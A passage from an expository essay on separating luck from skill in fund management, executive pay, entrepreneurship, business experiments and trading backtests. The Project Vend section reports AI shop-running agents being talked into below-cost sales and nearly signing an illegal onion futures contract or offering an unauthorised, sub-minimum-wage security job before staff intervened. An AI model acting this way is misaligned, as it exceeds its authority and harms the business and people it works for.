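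Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on artificial five-year records in which they knew who was skilled. When nobody was, Kosowski and colleagues' method should have wrongly found skill 5% of the time, but it did so 8.5% to 23.2% of the time, depending on which part of the ranking it examined. Fama and French's method usually missed real skill. When Harvey and Liu gave 5% of managers a true ratio of 0.75 a year, it detected that anyone was skilled in at most 15% of trials. It missed them because random draws sometimes cut the returns of a fund with a short history even further, for example from 23 months to 11, which can produce extremely high t-statistics that real funds then have to beat. After correcting for this, Harvey and Liu concluded that the answer lies between those of the two earlier papers.

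These tests check whether any skilled managers exist. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, tried to count them. Their method uses each fund's p-value, which is the chance that a fund with a true alpha of zero would show a result at least as far from zero as that fund's. Among funds whose true alpha is zero, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while skilled and unskilled funds should have p-values close to 0.

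Suppose 375 of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.5. The method assumes that all of these are zero-alpha funds and that another 375 zero-alpha funds have p-values below 0.5, for a total of 750. In a two-sided test at the 10% level, 5% of the 750, or about 38, will show a significantly positive alpha by luck. If 56 funds show a significantly positive alpha, about 18 of them are probably skilled.

Barras and colleagues applied this method to 2,076 US funds from 1975 to 2006. They classified 75.4% as having zero alpha after costs, 24.0% as having negative alpha and 0.6% as having positive alpha. The 0.6% was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Before expenses, 9.6% had a positive alpha.

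The method can work only if skilled funds have small p-values, which is unlikely when their records are short and noisy. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, simulated funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% a year and found that the method labelled 65% of them as zero-alpha. Adding more funds doesn't help, because each fund's record is still just as short. They also noticed that the original results conflict. If 75% of funds earn zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% must earn a positive alpha before expenses, yet the method found only about 10%.

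In a reply with the same title, Scaillet, Barras and Wermers (2019) extended the data to 2018 and reduced the error rate for a 2% alpha to 32%. At that rate, the method would still miss about a third of managers whose skill is worth 2% a year to clients, so the 0.6% is probably too low. A later refinement, *Mutual Funds’ Conditional Performance Free of Data Snooping Bias*, also uses fund characteristics and detects more of the skilled funds in simulations.

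### Do winners repeat?

A simpler test is to rank funds in one period and check how they do in the next. Mark Carhart's *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997) did this for 1,892 US funds from 1962 to 1993, including those that later closed. The top tenth in one year beat the bottom tenth by about eight percentage points in the next. Carhart attributed 4.6 of those points to the kinds of shares the funds held, especially shares that had recently risen, which tend to keep rising for a while. Expenses explained another 0.7 points, and trading costs about one point. Much of the rest came from the worst funds, which kept doing badly.

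Kosowski and colleagues dispute part of this. Using simulations instead of Carhart's standard tests, they found that the alphas of the top tenth of funds did persist. Fama and French distrust persistence tests because ranking funds on a short record mostly sorts them by luck, so a test may show little persistence even if some managers are skilled.

S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that only 4.5% of large-company funds that began in the top half stayed there in all five years. S&P concludes that success usually comes from luck. But if rankings were random each year, half of the remaining funds would keep their place in each of the four later years, leaving about 6.25%. The shortfall suggests some other influence, such as a change in which types of share were doing well.

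The figures also vary widely between editions. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024*, Di Gioia, Ganti and Malinowski report that 18% of above-median small-company funds stayed above the median for two more years, compared with 36% in the previous edition and the 25% expected by chance.

Stricter tests can be even less informative. Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026) emphasises that no mid-cap fund in the top quarter in 2021 remained there through 2025. A fund would do so by chance one time in 256. If 100 funds started in the top quarter, the probability that none stayed there would be 68% by chance alone, and 46% if skill doubled each fund's chance of staying through 2025.

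A firm gave the psychologist Daniel Kahneman eight years of results for about 25 wealth advisers, whose bonuses depended on their yearly scores. He calculated the correlation between the advisers' rankings in each of the 28 pairs of years. The average correlation was 0.01, and he concluded in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the firm was rewarding luck as if it were skill.

With so few advisers and years, chance alone would typically move that average by about 0.04 in either direction. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* describes research by Cornell that attributes about 92% of the variation in funds' performance to noise. If the other 8% were lasting skill, rankings in different years would have a correlation of about 0.08, which an analyst with a table the size of Kahneman's would detect only slightly more than half the time. Kahneman's result is good evidence against basing bonuses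 on one year's ranking, but the advisers may still have differed modestly in skill.

### Skill that clients never receive

In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argue that clients' returns are the wrong measure of a manager's skill. In their model, clients watch managers' returns and move money to those who seem skilled. A manager's edge shrinks as the fund grows, because larger trades move prices and a bigger fund also has to invest in weaker ideas. Clients keep adding money until they expect an excess return of zero after fees.

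Two hypothetical managers, Asha and Ben, each charge 1% a year. Asha would beat her benchmark by 4% on the first dollar she invests, and Ben would beat his by 2%. Each loses one percentage point of that edge for every $100 million under management. Clients give Asha money until she has $300 million and Ben until he has $100 million, at which point each beats the benchmark by 1%, just enough to cover the fee. Their percentage returns are then identical before and after fees, although Asha is more skilled. In dollars, she beats the benchmark by $3 million a year and Ben by $1 million.

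The model also explains why successful managers might not repeat their success. Once clients have recognised Asha's skill and invested accordingly, her expected excess return after fees is zero.

Berk and Jules van Binsbergen based a measure of skill on this argument in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015). They multiplied each fund's size by the difference between its return before fees and its benchmark's return, and called the result value added. The benchmark was a mix of the Vanguard index funds that investors could have bought at the time. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and differences between funds persisted for as long as ten years. Better managers ran larger funds and collected more in fees. But more than half of the funds had negative value added, so the positive average depended on large gains at a minority of funds.

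Fama and French reject most of the 2004 model's predictions. The model implies that active funds should have an alpha of zero after costs, but in their data the funds' combined alpha was negative by about the amount of the expenses, and most individual funds also had negative alphas. Fama and French also object that investors as a whole cannot have a positive alpha before costs. Mutual funds could have one if other investors lost to them, but they found that the funds' combined alpha before expenses was close to zero.

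Barras and colleagues found evidence both for and against Berk and Green's model. Among the funds that attracted the most new money, they classified 18% as skilled over the five years up to the inflow but only 2.4% over the next five, much as the model predicts. However, funds with negative alphas kept underperforming for long periods, whereas clients in the model would have withdrawn their money.

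The dollar measure also has a weakness, because a fund's size multiplies luck as well as skill. One lucky percentage point in a $20 billion fund counts as $200 million of value added. A fund may also be large because its owner has a good sales force. Researchers disagree about which quantity to call skill. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou list several definitions, including the alpha on the first dollar invested, which would be 4% for Asha and 2% for Ben. An employer choosing someone to run a small account would care most about that figure, while the owner of a large fund company might prefer value added.

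### Day traders in Taiwan and Brazil

If professional managers gain from trading, individual investors are probably among the losers. In *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (2009), Brad Barber, Yi-Tsung Lee, Yu-Jane Liu and Terrance Odean examined the complete trading records of the Taiwanese stock market from 1995 to 1999. Trading reduced individuals' returns by 3.8 percentage points a year, while institutions gained 1.5 points after commissions and taxes.

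Some individuals still did well repeatedly. In *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (2014), the same four researchers studied Taiwanese day traders, who buy and sell the same share within a day, from 1992 to 2006. They ranked the traders by their returns in one year and measured how they did in the next. The top 500 went on to earn an average of 0.61% a day before fees and 0.38% after fees. The lowest-ranked traders lost 0.29% a day after fees.

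Luck in the ranking year could not have produced the next year's profits, so those profits are stronger evidence of skill than a high position in a single ranking. Each year's ranking of day traders is also based on many more separate bets than a ranking of fund managers would be. But of the hundreds of thousands of people who day-traded in a typical year, fewer than 1% could reliably make money after fees.

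Fernando Chague, Rodrigo De-Losso and Bruno Giovannetti, in *Day Trading for a Living?* (2020), followed everyone who began day trading in Brazilian stock-index futures between 2013 and 2015. Of these 19,646 people, 1,551 day traded for more than 300 days. Among those 1,551, 97% lost money and fewer than 1% earned more than a bank teller's starting salary. The researchers found no sign that traders improved with experience.

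The most successful person earned an average of $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560. Over 300 days, that gives a t-statistic of about 2.1. If all 1,551 people had traded with no edge and no costs, about 28 would have reached a t-statistic that high by luck. The Brazilian record therefore doesn't establish that even its top earner was skilled. It is still compatible with the Taiwanese finding, because 1% of 1,551 is only about 15 people.

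### Gaps in the records

Unsuccessful funds often disappear. Di Gioia and colleagues report that 25% of US share funds in the bottom quarter for 2014–2019 closed or merged within the next five years, compared with 7% in the top quarter. Of the funds that bought large, fast-growing US companies two decades ago, 66% have since closed and fewer than 1% outperformed, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026). A list of the funds on sale today would omit most of that group and make the average manager's results look better than those clients actually got, a distortion called survivorship bias.

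Modern databases keep the records of closed funds, but some failures never enter them. Fund companies often start new funds with their own money and open them to the public only if the early returns are good. The database then includes early returns only for the successful funds. To reduce this bias, Fama and French ignored each fund's returns until the fund held $5 million.

They also focused on the years after 1983 because about 15% of funds before then reported only annual returns. Those funds did much worse than the others, and leaving them out would have raised the average return by 0.65 percentage points a year. For comparison, active funds trailed their benchmarks by 0.8 to 1 point a year in the later period.

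Even a complete database covers few independent years. Fama and French's 3,156 funds all traded during the same period of about 23 years, and many owned the same shares, so they provide far less evidence than 3,156 independent funds would. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou found that the false-discovery method might not give accurate estimates even with 200 years of returns.

Firms also don't assign managers to funds at random. A manager at a large firm may have better analysts and lower trading costs than a rival, so part of the manager's record is due to the firm. Clients also send more money to managers who have done well, as Asha's did, which makes the next year's return harder to earn. To separate a manager's contribution from the firm's, a researcher would want to assign managers to funds at random and give them equal sums to invest, but few clients would accept this with their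 own savings.

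## Company results and randomised business experiments

Company boards don't assign chief executives at random either. A successful company can attract a stronger candidate, and a struggling one may replace its chief executive just before a recovery that would have happened anyway. But most large companies have several chief executives over the decades, so researchers can compare results under different executives at the same firm.

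### Dividing up the variation in profit

These studies usually measure return on assets, which is a year's profit divided by the value of what the company owns. Researchers test how well averages predict it. They start with the average for each calendar year, which captures booms and recessions, then add each industry's average, each company's own average and finally each chief executive's average. At each step they record how much more of the variation in return on assets the averages explain, and credit the improvement to the factor they just added.

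Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, estimated how much of the variation in results at 1,399 US companies from 1993 to 2012 each factor explained. The calendar year explained 2.5%, the industry 9.3%, the company 25.8% and the chief executive 18.0%, which left 44.4% unexplained. These shares depend heavily on the order in which the factors enter the analysis. When they entered the chief executives first, the executives' share rose to 52.8%, because an executive's average also contains most of what is distinctive about the company and its industry.

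In 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza argued that most of this "CEO effect" is what chance would produce. He kept the real list of companies and chief executives but replaced every profit figure with a random number. The executives could not have influenced these numbers, yet the method attributed 13.3% of the variation to them on average, compared with 17.7% when he used the real profits. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation could clearly be distinguished from chance.

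The method finds an effect in random numbers because the average of a few random numbers is seldom exactly zero. A chief executive with three lucky years has a high average, and the method counts that luck as the executive's effect. Quigley and Graffin's data contain 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies, so the last step adds 2,228 averages to explain 20,348 yearly results. The number of added averages is 11% of the number of results, and Quigley and Graffin also found an effect of 11.0% when they repeated Fitza's simulation.

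Quigley and Graffin replied that Fitza had overstated the role of chance. Real profits are only partly noise, so the extra averages pick up less noise from them than from random numbers, which are all noise. A standard correction for the number of averages reduces the executives' share to 13.0% in the real data and to zero in the random data. They also used a multilevel model, which estimates how much executives' underlying results differ after allowing for the scatter that short tenures produce. It gave a CEO effect of 21.8% with real profits and 0.1% with random numbers.

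Neither correction accounts for luck that lasts as long as the executive does. Fitza's random numbers were independent from year to year, but a chief executive may inherit a product that sells well for a decade. Quigley and Graffin mention Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches at General Motors. They expect such accidents to cancel out over many executives. Luck does cancel out in an average, but the CEO effect measures spread, and luck that is unrelated to ability increases the spread. If ability and lasting luck each contribute a standard deviation of three percentage points to profit, executives' results will have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and the method will attribute all of that spread to the executives.

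Fitza (2017) answered in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that the CEO effect is "almost indistinguishable" from luck under more realistic assumptions about chance, whichever method researchers use. Other researchers have since found a high CEO effect in a much larger sample, according to a replication listed by FORRT's *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance*. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but it can't show how much of the effect is lasting luck.

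How much a board can learn from one executive's record depends heavily on which side of the dispute is right. In Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model, the standard deviation of profit is about 3.7 points between executives and about 5.7 points from year to year. Their data cover the average executive for 5.6 years. If the whole CEO effect were ability, ability would account for about 70% of the variance in executives' average results, compared with the 12% that Fama and French's figures imply for fund managers. If half of the effect were lasting luck, the share would fall to about 35%.

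### Pay for luck

The oil industry allows a cleaner test because one large source of luck, the world oil price, is visible and outside the control of any American oil company's chief executive. In 2001 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that executives' pay responded just as much to changes in company value caused by oil prices as to changes in company value generally. They called this pattern "pay for luck".

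Davis and Hausman (2018), in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?*, repeated the test with 78 US oil and gas companies from 1992 to 2016. They measured how executives' pay changed with the part of each company's value that oil prices predicted. A 10% rise in value caused by oil prices increased pay by about 2%.

In the standard theory of incentives, which goes back to a 1979 paper by Bengt Holmström, a board should filter any luck it can observe out of executive pay. Paying for luck makes an executive's income riskier without giving them a reason to work harder. A board could filter out luck by comparing the company's results with those of its rivals, much as an investor subtracts a benchmark return. Davis and Hausman report that the evidence on whether boards do so is mixed and depends largely on which companies a researcher counts as rivals.

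Boards may be mistaking luck for skill, or executives may have too much influence over their own pay. Davis and Hausman found two patterns that fit the second explanation. Rising oil prices increased pay more than falling prices reduced it, and the effect was larger at companies with more insiders on the board. But executives may also have more work to do when oil is expensive, and other studies suggest that boards raise pay in good times to keep executives from leaving. Davis and Hausman could not clearly separate these explanations, and their evidence comes from a single history of oil prices. Whatever the cause, an oil executive's bonus is a poor guide to ability, even though the profit is real.

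### Founders who succeed twice

Luck in the market of a founder's first company cannot directly explain the result of their second. In *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship*, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2009) studied 8,753 founders whose companies received venture capital between 1986 and 2000. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. After adjustments for industry, year and other differences, founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of succeeding again. The chance was 22% for founders who had previously failed and 21% for first-time founders, so experience without success made little difference.

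Some founders' first successes depended heavily on timing. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Gompers and colleagues therefore divided the result of each founder's first company into the part predicted by its industry and founding year and a remainder, which they called managerial skill. Both parts predicted success in the next company. Founders who had entered a good industry in a good year tended to do so again, which the researchers took as evidence that timing is a skill.

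That evidence is weaker than it looks because the repeated good timing was concentrated in internet and biotechnology companies. Gompers and colleagues adjusted for differences in success rates between industries, but many founders may still have benefited from the same boom. More than half of founders' later companies were in the same industry as their first, so a founder who stayed in one industry during a long boom could appear to be skilled at timing.

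A first success can also help cause the second, because engineers and customers may prefer a founder who has already taken a company public, even if that founder was lucky. Gompers and colleagues found signs of this: founders whose first success owed much to timing later started companies that beat others founded in the same industry and year, but founders who had first shown managerial skill didn't go on to choose better times. Gompers and colleagues think reputation explains this better than a simple link between timing and managerial skill. An investor may not care whether a founder's advantage comes from skill or reputation, but someone who wants to copy the founder's methods should.

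### Field experiments with businesses

Random assignment removes the link between a company's history and the decision a researcher wants to study. Researchers introduce a change at some companies, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. Luck still affects every company's profit, but it is as likely to help one group as the other.

For *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India. The practices these plants adopted raised productivity by 17% in the first year by improving quality and efficiency and reducing inventory. Within three years the advised firms had opened more plants. The trial was small, with 14 treated plants and six control plants belonging to 17 firms. The researchers measured output every week, but, as with daily share returns, measuring the same few plants frequently adds much less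 information than measuring more plants would.

The firms had not adopted these practices earlier mostly because they lacked information about them. Badly managed firms survived competition because well-managed rivals could grow only as far as their owners' time allowed. This is direct evidence that survival is a poor sign of good management, as Alchian had argued in theory.

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices but were still much better managed than the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. Managers often blamed staff turnover and directors' lack of time for the dropped practices, so some of what looked like a firm's skill had left with particular employees.

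*Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* (McKenzie and Sansone, 2019) tested whether anyone can pick successful businesses in advance, using a business plan competition in Nigeria. Nearly 24,000 people had applied, and 1,200 winners received grants of about $50,000 each. The judges' scores for the plans had no correlation with survival, employment, sales or profit three years later. Machine learning did no noticeably better than simple models based on a few facts about the applicant, such as age, sex, ability and type of business. A World Bank blog post adds that a Raven test, which measures reasoning with visual puzzles, often predicted success as well as the full models.

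All the methods predicted poorly, and noise in profits probably explains part of this. If lasting differences between applicants accounted for a tenth of the variation in later profit, the scores of a judge who knew those differences perfectly would correlate only 0.32 with profit. But the judges' correlation was about zero, so noise can't be the whole explanation. The test covered only people who had got far enough to submit a plan, and judges might do better at sorting good plans from hopeless ones.

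The Nigerian result is a reason to be cautious about experiments that use plan scores as their outcome. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), 36 students who practised with an AI system scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for 16 students who did not. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The students who practised with AI wrote better plans by the graders' standards, but they may not run better businesses.

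Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, used revenue and profit instead. They recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya in 2023 and gave 322 randomly chosen owners access to a WhatsApp adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other 318 were the control group. The owners reported their revenue and profit in three surveys before the adviser became available and four afterwards.

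After the experiment began, owners with the adviser averaged 25,987 shillings a month in profit, and those without it averaged 25,699. The gap is about 1%, while monthly profits had a standard deviation of roughly 30,000 shillings. A single survey of 640 such owners has a standard error of about 2,500 shillings, a tenth of average profit. Repeated surveys and adjustments for earlier results reduced the error, but the researchers still could not detect an average effect on revenue and profit.

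The average effect combined different results for weaker and stronger businesses. Otis and colleagues found that the adviser made owners with below-median earlier results nearly 10% worse off, while the others may have gained over 15%. The loss is better established than the gain, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.09 respectively after a correction for testing several effects. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an April 2026 article about the trial in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports the 15% gain without this caveat.

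Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. According to the article, this was because weaker owners lacked the judgement to reject generic or misleading suggestions. For example, a general tip to cut prices could reduce profit, while a suggestion suited to the particular shop could raise it. If so, the trial measured the adviser and the owner together. The final survey came less than three months after most owners gained access, too soon to show the effect of advice that takes a year to raise profit. The trial also used a model that is now several generations old.

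Rembrand Koning, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, has since worked on an experiment with 515 startups. According to Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, companies in the experiment gained when their teams learned where to reorganise work around AI, rather than only receiving the tools. If so, a company's results here too depended on how people used a model as well as on the model itself.

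### How an A/B test works

Websites can run randomised trials on their customers every day. In an A/B test, a program randomly assigns each visitor to one of two versions of a page, and the company compares what the two groups buy. For example, a shop can test whether to show delivery costs earlier by doing so for half of its visitors. It chooses the measure and sample size beforehand, runs both versions over the same days so that weather, holidays and advertising affect both groups alike, and adopts the new page if sales improve.

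Small improvements require enormous samples. Suppose 5% of visitors buy something, which is called a conversion rate of 5%, and the new page would raise this by 1% of its present level, to 5.05%. That is 50 extra purchases per 100,000 visitors. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the number of visitors needed in each group is

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

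where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The 2.8 is the same expected t-statistic that a fund manager needs for an 80% chance of detection. Here the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0479) ÷ 0.0005², or about 3 million visitors per group.

| Relative lift | New conversion rate | Visitors per group | Days needed at 10,000 visitors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.05% | 3,000,000 | 600 |
| 5% | 5.25% | 122,000 | 24 |
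| 10% | 5.5% | 31,000 | 6 |
| 20% | 6% | 8,200 | 2 |

A small shop would need nearly two years to detect the 1% lift, and its customers and products might change in that time. A site with 10 million daily visitors would have enough data within a day, but would normally run the test for at least a week to include both weekdays and weekends. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) tested the effect of generative AI on sales at a large online retailer, in experiments involving millions of users and products.

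With samples that large, passing a test is much stronger evidence than it is for a fund manager. If 10 of 100 proposed changes really help, about eight of them will pass, along with two or three of the 90 useless ones. Nearly 80% of the changes that pass are therefore real improvements, whereas in the earlier example of 1,000 fund managers, a third of those who passed were skilled.

Judging a person's skill at proposing changes takes much longer than judging a single change with an A/B test. Suppose 15% of one designer's proposals succeed, compared with 10% of a colleague's. By the same formula, each would need about 680 tested proposals before the company had an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few designers will ever have that many ideas tested, even at a company that can measure each idea precisely.

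The choice of measure can also mislead. A fault in Microsoft's Bing search engine once raised revenue while making the search results worse. A two-week test will miss customers who get annoyed and leave after it ends.

### Decisions that companies can't randomise

Many of the decisions chief executives are best known for happen only once. A company can't buy its main rival for half its customers and leave the rival independent for the other half. It could compare itself with similar companies that didn't buy a rival, but those companies probably had reasons for not buying, so the comparison would have the same problems as the CEO studies.

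Decisions with slow effects are also hard to test. A carmaker could in principle choose at random which factories to modernise, but by the time the results arrived, the managers would have moved to other jobs and the car market might have changed. Research programmes and reputations, too, take years to affect profit.

Some decisions change the behaviour of people outside the test. A supermarket might cut prices in five towns and see profits rise because its rivals didn't notice. If it cut prices everywhere, the rivals might cut theirs too. In an online test, shoppers offered a discount may also buy the last items in stock, leaving fewer for shoppers who pay full price. The test would then count sales taken from the full-price group as a benefit of the discount. Companies can reduce the problem by randomising whole towns or weeks, but this gives them far fewer independent results.

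### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* studied business skill by having the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with help from the AI evaluation company Andon Labs. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model had to choose stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

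The results improved in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic had by then replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, but it had also changed much else:

- The model had new instructions, including a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before it made an offer.
- It could see what each item in stock had cost, browse suppliers' websites, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering.
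- A second AI agent, named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, and a third designed and sold branded goods.
- The business had added a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London.

The customers, Anthropic's staff, had also grown tired of pressing the model for discounts, although they had found other ways to trick it. Andon Labs had bought a laser etching machine, which made it easier to sell engraved tungsten cubes at a profit. Since all of this happened over the same months, we can't tell from the profit record how much of the improvement came from the better model.

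It is hard to tell how much the AI chief executive contributed to the shop's recovery. After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concluded that the business may have made money "in spite of the CEO" and gave more credit to the checking procedures and research tools. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about the process, since Anthropic ran no comparable shop without those procedures and tools.

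Anthropic could have separated the effects of the model, the instructions, the tools and the AI chief executive by running 16 shops, one for each combination of old and new. A shop could still look well managed just because its customers were unusually hungry, so each combination would need several shops. A simulation such as Andon Labs' Vending-Bench can repeat the same conditions far more cheaply, but Anthropic notes that simulations can only partly predict how agents will behave in the real world.

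Staff also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and stopped the models from making some mistakes. One employee kept them from signing a contract for the future delivery of onions, which would have broken a 1958 US law. Another pointed out that the shopkeeper had no authority to hire a security guard, and that its offer of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. Without this help, the same models might have had worse results.

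In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (published April 2026), Claude models haggled over people's belongings, including a set of 19 ping-pong balls for which one model offered $3. Small sales like these are easier to randomise than a shop, because an experimenter can assign hundreds of them to different models and compare the prices each gets.

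## Backtests and the search for the best result

While even a small sale takes goods, a buyer and some time, a computer with a file of old prices can backtest five years of trading in a second or so. A researcher can therefore try thousands of versions of a trading rule in an afternoon, instead of the ten in the earlier example, and the luckiest will look even better.

### The best of many worthless rules

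Suppose a researcher tests N rules that have no edge and whose results are independent of each other. Over y years, luck spreads their yearly Sharpe ratios around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√y, or 0.45 for five years. Bailey and colleagues use this approximation for the highest of the N ratios:

expected best ≈ [(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(e × N))] ÷ √y

The constants are γ ≈ 0.577 and e ≈ 2.718. Z(p) is the value that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below with probability p, so Z(0.99) is 2.326. With 100 rules and five years of data, the calculation has three steps:

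1. Z(1 − 1/100) is 2.326, and multiplying it by 0.423 gives 0.98.
2. Z(1 − 1/271.8) is 2.68, and multiplying it by 0.577 gives 1.55.
3. The two add up to 2.53, and dividing by √5 gives 1.13.

So a researcher with 100 useless ideas should expect to finish with a rule whose backtest shows a yearly ratio above 1.

| Independent tries | Expected best ratio on five years of data | Years of data that bring the expected best down to 1 |
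|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 14.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.18 | 23.7 |

The expected best ratio rises slowly with the number of tries, and for a million tries it is less than twice what it is for 100. But a researcher can reach 100 tries almost without noticing, since a rule with seven yes-or-no settings has 128 versions.

Bailey and colleagues illustrate this by asking, as hedge fund managers often do, whether some part of the month is a good time to hold an investment. They generated 1,000 days of prices at random, so no such time existed. They tried 8,800 versions of a monthly rule, varying the entry day, the holding period, the loss at which to exit and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version entered on the 11th business day and held for four days. It had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that didn't account for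 the number of versions tried gave a chance of less than 1% that such a result would occur by luck.

For 8,800 independent rules and four years of data, the formula predicts a best ratio of about 1.9. A ratio of 1.27 is closer to what 100 independent rules would produce. Many of the 8,800 versions were nearly identical, since a rule that buys on the 11th and one that buys on the 12th hold the investment on mostly the same days.

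### How much data a search needs

The last column of the table is what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length, found by solving the formula for y. To keep the luckiest worthless rule's average ratio at or below 1, the researcher needs a number of years equal to the square of the expression in square brackets. Two years of data allows about seven independent tries, and five years allows 45.

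A backtest of the minimum length can still mislead. At that length, the best of the worthless rules has a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average, and often a higher one. For a million tries, the minimum is almost 24 years of data, and the oldest data may come from a market that no longer exists.

In these examples the winner's true ratio is zero, so a client who follows it should expect to lose only the costs of trading. Bailey and colleagues argue that the outcome is often worse. They simulated strategies whose gains tend to reverse, and found that those with the best first half usually had the worst second half. One simulation guarantees this result by forcing every strategy to finish with the same total, so a strong first half must be followed by a weak second one. A more realistic simulation lets results drift back towards a long-run level, as they might when too many traders crowd into the same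 investment. If real strategies behave like that, an excellent backtest is a reason to expect losses.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

A researcher can use the minimum backtest length to plan a search. To judge the winner afterwards, Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a test that corrects for the number of tries and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. It works in four steps:

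1. Count the tries and calculate the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios.
2. Multiply that standard deviation by the expression in square brackets above. The result is the bar, which is the ratio that the best of that many worthless rules would reach on average.
3. Subtract the bar from the winner's ratio and divide by the standard error of the winner's ratio.
4. Look up the probability that a draw from a bell curve falls below this number. That probability is the deflated Sharpe ratio, and analysts usually require at least 0.95.

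Suppose the best of 100 tries on five years of data has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5. Judged alone, it has a t-statistic of about 3.4 and would pass almost any test. But if the 100 ratios have a standard deviation of 0.45, the best would be expected to reach 1.13 by luck alone. A ratio of 1.5 is 0.37 above that, or 0.83 standard errors, which gives a deflated ratio of only 0.80. Reaching the 0.95 needed to pass would take a Sharpe ratio of about 1.87.

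The standard error in step 3 grows when a strategy has occasional large losses. For a strategy with a yearly ratio of 1.5, monthly returns with a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 12 (a bell curve has 0 and 3) increase it by nearly 50%. But the researcher has to estimate skewness and kurtosis from the record. If the crash insurer's record happened to contain no crash, the correction would barely change the standard error.

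As with the 1,000 fund managers, the chance that a rule is good depends on how common good rules are, so a deflated ratio of 0.80 doesn't mean that the rule has an 80% chance of being good. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this misreading among five common mistakes, along with ignoring the number of tries.

The econometrician Halbert White had published a different remedy, the Reality Check, in 2000. It works much like the simulation that Fama and French later ran on fund managers, but it compares the real winner only with the best rule in each simulated history. Rules that are nearly identical also perform alike in the simulated histories, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate how many of the tries were independent. However, the method requires the full results of every rule, including the failures.

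Academic journals face the same problem when many researchers look for patterns in share returns. Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* (2015) points out that someone who tries 100 variables should expect some to reach a t-statistic of 2 by chance. In 2016 Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu recommended that any newly discovered pattern reach a t-statistic of 3. This threshold is easy to apply because it doesn't require counting how many patterns were tried. But the best of about 420 independent worthless rules reaches 3 on average, so the threshold is too low for a search that tests a million.

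### Splitting the record into blocks

Researchers often try to avoid this by testing the chosen rule out of sample, on data held back from the search. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) lists several problems with this. An experienced researcher already knows roughly what markets did in the years held back. A researcher who dislikes the result can change the rule and test again, which turns the held-out data into in-sample data. And a single held-out period may be too short, or so unusual that a good rule fails or a bad one passes.

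Researchers can prevent peeking by testing a strategy on data that don't exist yet. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk for presenting a strategy at a conference and announcing that they would publish its results six months later. But few researchers want to wait, and six months of results is a very short record.

Their own method uses the existing data more thoroughly, and it checks the search as a whole instead of the winning rule alone:

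1. Put the daily gains and losses of every version in a table, with one column for each version.
2. Cut the table into 16 consecutive blocks of equal length.
3. Take eight blocks as in-sample data and find the version with the highest Sharpe ratio in them.
4. Rank all the versions on the other eight blocks and note where that winner comes.
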